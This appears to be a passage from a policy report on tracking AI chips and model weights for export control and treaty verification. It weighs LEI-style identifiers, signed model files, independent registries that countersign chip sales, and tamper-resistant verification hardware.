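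Most companies got a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) only when a rule required one. Under EU rules that took effect on 3 January 2018, an investment firm could not trade for a corporate client that lacked an LEI, a policy the industry called "no LEI, no trade". The number of LEIs roughly doubled during 2017, to about a million, and has since passed two million. That is still a small share of the world's companies, and many holders have let their annual renewals lapse.

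The example of the LEI supports building something new, but the LEI changed less than FlexHEGs would. GLEIF accredits local issuers, which check applicants against existing company registers where they can. The LEI added a common code and common rules to those registers without requiring anyone to replace equipment.

Companies have had to report their parents since 2017, so a joined chip record could also take that information from the existing identifier. This would be useful because the US rule on remote access depends on where a customer's ultimate parent is. But companies report their parents themselves, using a definition based on accounting rules, and can decline for certain reasons, so a Chinese investor could control a cloud customer without appearing as its parent.

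### Who could refuse an unlisted chip or model

For chips, BIS is best placed to act as the European regulators did. It could refuse a licence unless the application gave the buyer's LEI and the site number, and the seller promised to file serial numbers on shipment. Since exporters already need licences for many sales to Southeast Asia, this condition would reach many buyers quickly. The condition would miss chips already sold, chips made in China and, unless BIS changed its terms, exports to companies with US headquarters. Other governments could apply the same condition to imports, but Malaysia does not yet require an import permit for AI chips.

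Chips have no equivalent of the browser, which checks a site on behalf of a user who wants protection. The holder of a smuggled chip does not want it checked. FlexHEGs could partly fill this gap because approved chips would not exchange data with unlisted ones. A few hundred smuggled chips would be less useful because they could not join an approved cluster, but 50,000 could still form a cluster of their own.

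For models that people download, the software that loads the weights could check signatures, much as browsers check certificates. If KServe or a popular program for running models rejected unsigned files by default, developers would have a strong reason to sign, because many users would keep the default even though they could switch it off. Hugging Face could also warn users before they download an unsigned model.

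NuGet, which distributes packages for Microsoft's .NET, has supported a countersignature from the distributing site since 2019, but according to McCann, installers do not require it by default. He compared eight software ecosystems and found none that required signatures from both the publisher and the distributing site and also made the user's software enforce them.

A customer who uses a model over a network never receives its files, so the loading software cannot check them for that customer. The European Commission could require developers to include a digest of the model's files when they notify it of a model with systemic risk, and an auditor could compare that digest with the files on the provider's servers. New York's DIGIT office would have to ask companies to name their models before it could require digests.

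### A staged route

These differences favour starting with the existing records and adding a new root only where those records fall short. Governments could begin in 2027 with common identifiers, serial numbers on licences and customs forms, and daily digests. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that physical inspections, which need no new technology, can often replace technical checks. Governments could reasonably move on once officials can trace nearly all newly exported chips from the factory to a named site.

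The next step is to add an independent second signature. When a chip changes hands, a registry outside the maker's control would check the factory certificate and the sale, then countersign the entry. Suppose Nvidia discovers in June that someone stole one of its certification keys in March. Today a verifier could not tell a certificate issued before the theft from one that the thief had forged and backdated. If the registry had countersigned each genuine certificate at the time of sale, those countersigned before March would still be credible.

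The registry's own key could leak too. McCann's design for software registries keeps a dated history of old keys, so that a registry can replace its key without invalidating earlier entries. But someone who stole an old key could backdate a signature, so a chip registry should also record every countersignature in a public log with independent witnesses.

New hardware would come last, and only where rivals must verify each other's use of chips. An export-control agency can rely on Nvidia and BIS, but a treaty limiting American and Chinese training runs cannot. Aarne and Petrie describe three ways to make the hardware acceptable to both sides:

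- Experts from each side examine an existing design. This is the quickest, but they might miss a subtle backdoor.
- The two sides design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other.
- Each side supplies its own guarantee processor, and the device locks if the two disagree. This might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%, and either side could sabotage the other's chips by making its processor disagree.

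The factories would need checking as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random one in every 1,000 finished devices. This would have about a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, and about a 95% chance for a batch of 3,000. The chance of catching a single compromised device is only 0.1%, and one may be enough to steal a model's weights. Sampling is therefore better suited to enforcing limits on large training runs, which need thousands of chips, than to protecting secrets.

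Although the hardware would be deployed last, O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers must start work on these mechanisms before a policy requires them, because new hardware takes so long to reach the market. An early start would cost $10–100 million, which would be cheap insurance for governments that might want a treaty in the early 2030s.

### When a temporary root becomes permanent

A fair objection to the staged route is that it might stop after the first step. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a scenario in which governments rely on an early commercial system as "a temporary solution" while they develop something better. By the time the replacement was ready, regulators, lenders and cloud customers would have built their software around Nvidia's service. Nvidia would have little reason to help replace it, and every year without a scandal would weaken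 the case for funding an alternative. If a scandal did come, the alternative might still be four to eight years away.

The internet address registries give this objection some support. Their engineers originally planned a single trust anchor but settled for five, and in 2023 the replacement for those five was still a proof of concept.

The LEI is a more hopeful example. In 2012 the US derivatives regulator needed company identifiers before the global system was ready, so it introduced an interim code in the format planned for the LEI. Companies kept the same 20 characters when the global system opened. A chip registry could likewise use an open format from the start and keep its own record of each chip's public key and sales history, so that a new authority could take over the entries without Nvidia's permission. Accepting AMD's root key alongside Nvidia's from the first day would also prevent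 the software from being designed around a single maker.

Even with open formats, registries would still depend on keys inside the chips. Data centres replace their chips every few years, which gives governments regular chances to change the hardware, but each new generation that ships with only the maker's key extends the dependence. Governments could set a date after which they will only buy chips with a second, independently controlled key. They buy enough chips for makers to take notice, though a government that needed chips quickly would be tempted to postpone the date.

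If officials waited for a better root of trust, the number of untracked chips would grow while they had no joined record. The objection is therefore a better reason to plan the exit early than to delay the start. The registry could test its exit plan once a year by running for a week without Nvidia's verification service, using its own copies of the keys and a sample of site visits. If it failed the test, officials would know that the temporary arrangement was becoming permanent and would still have time to change it.
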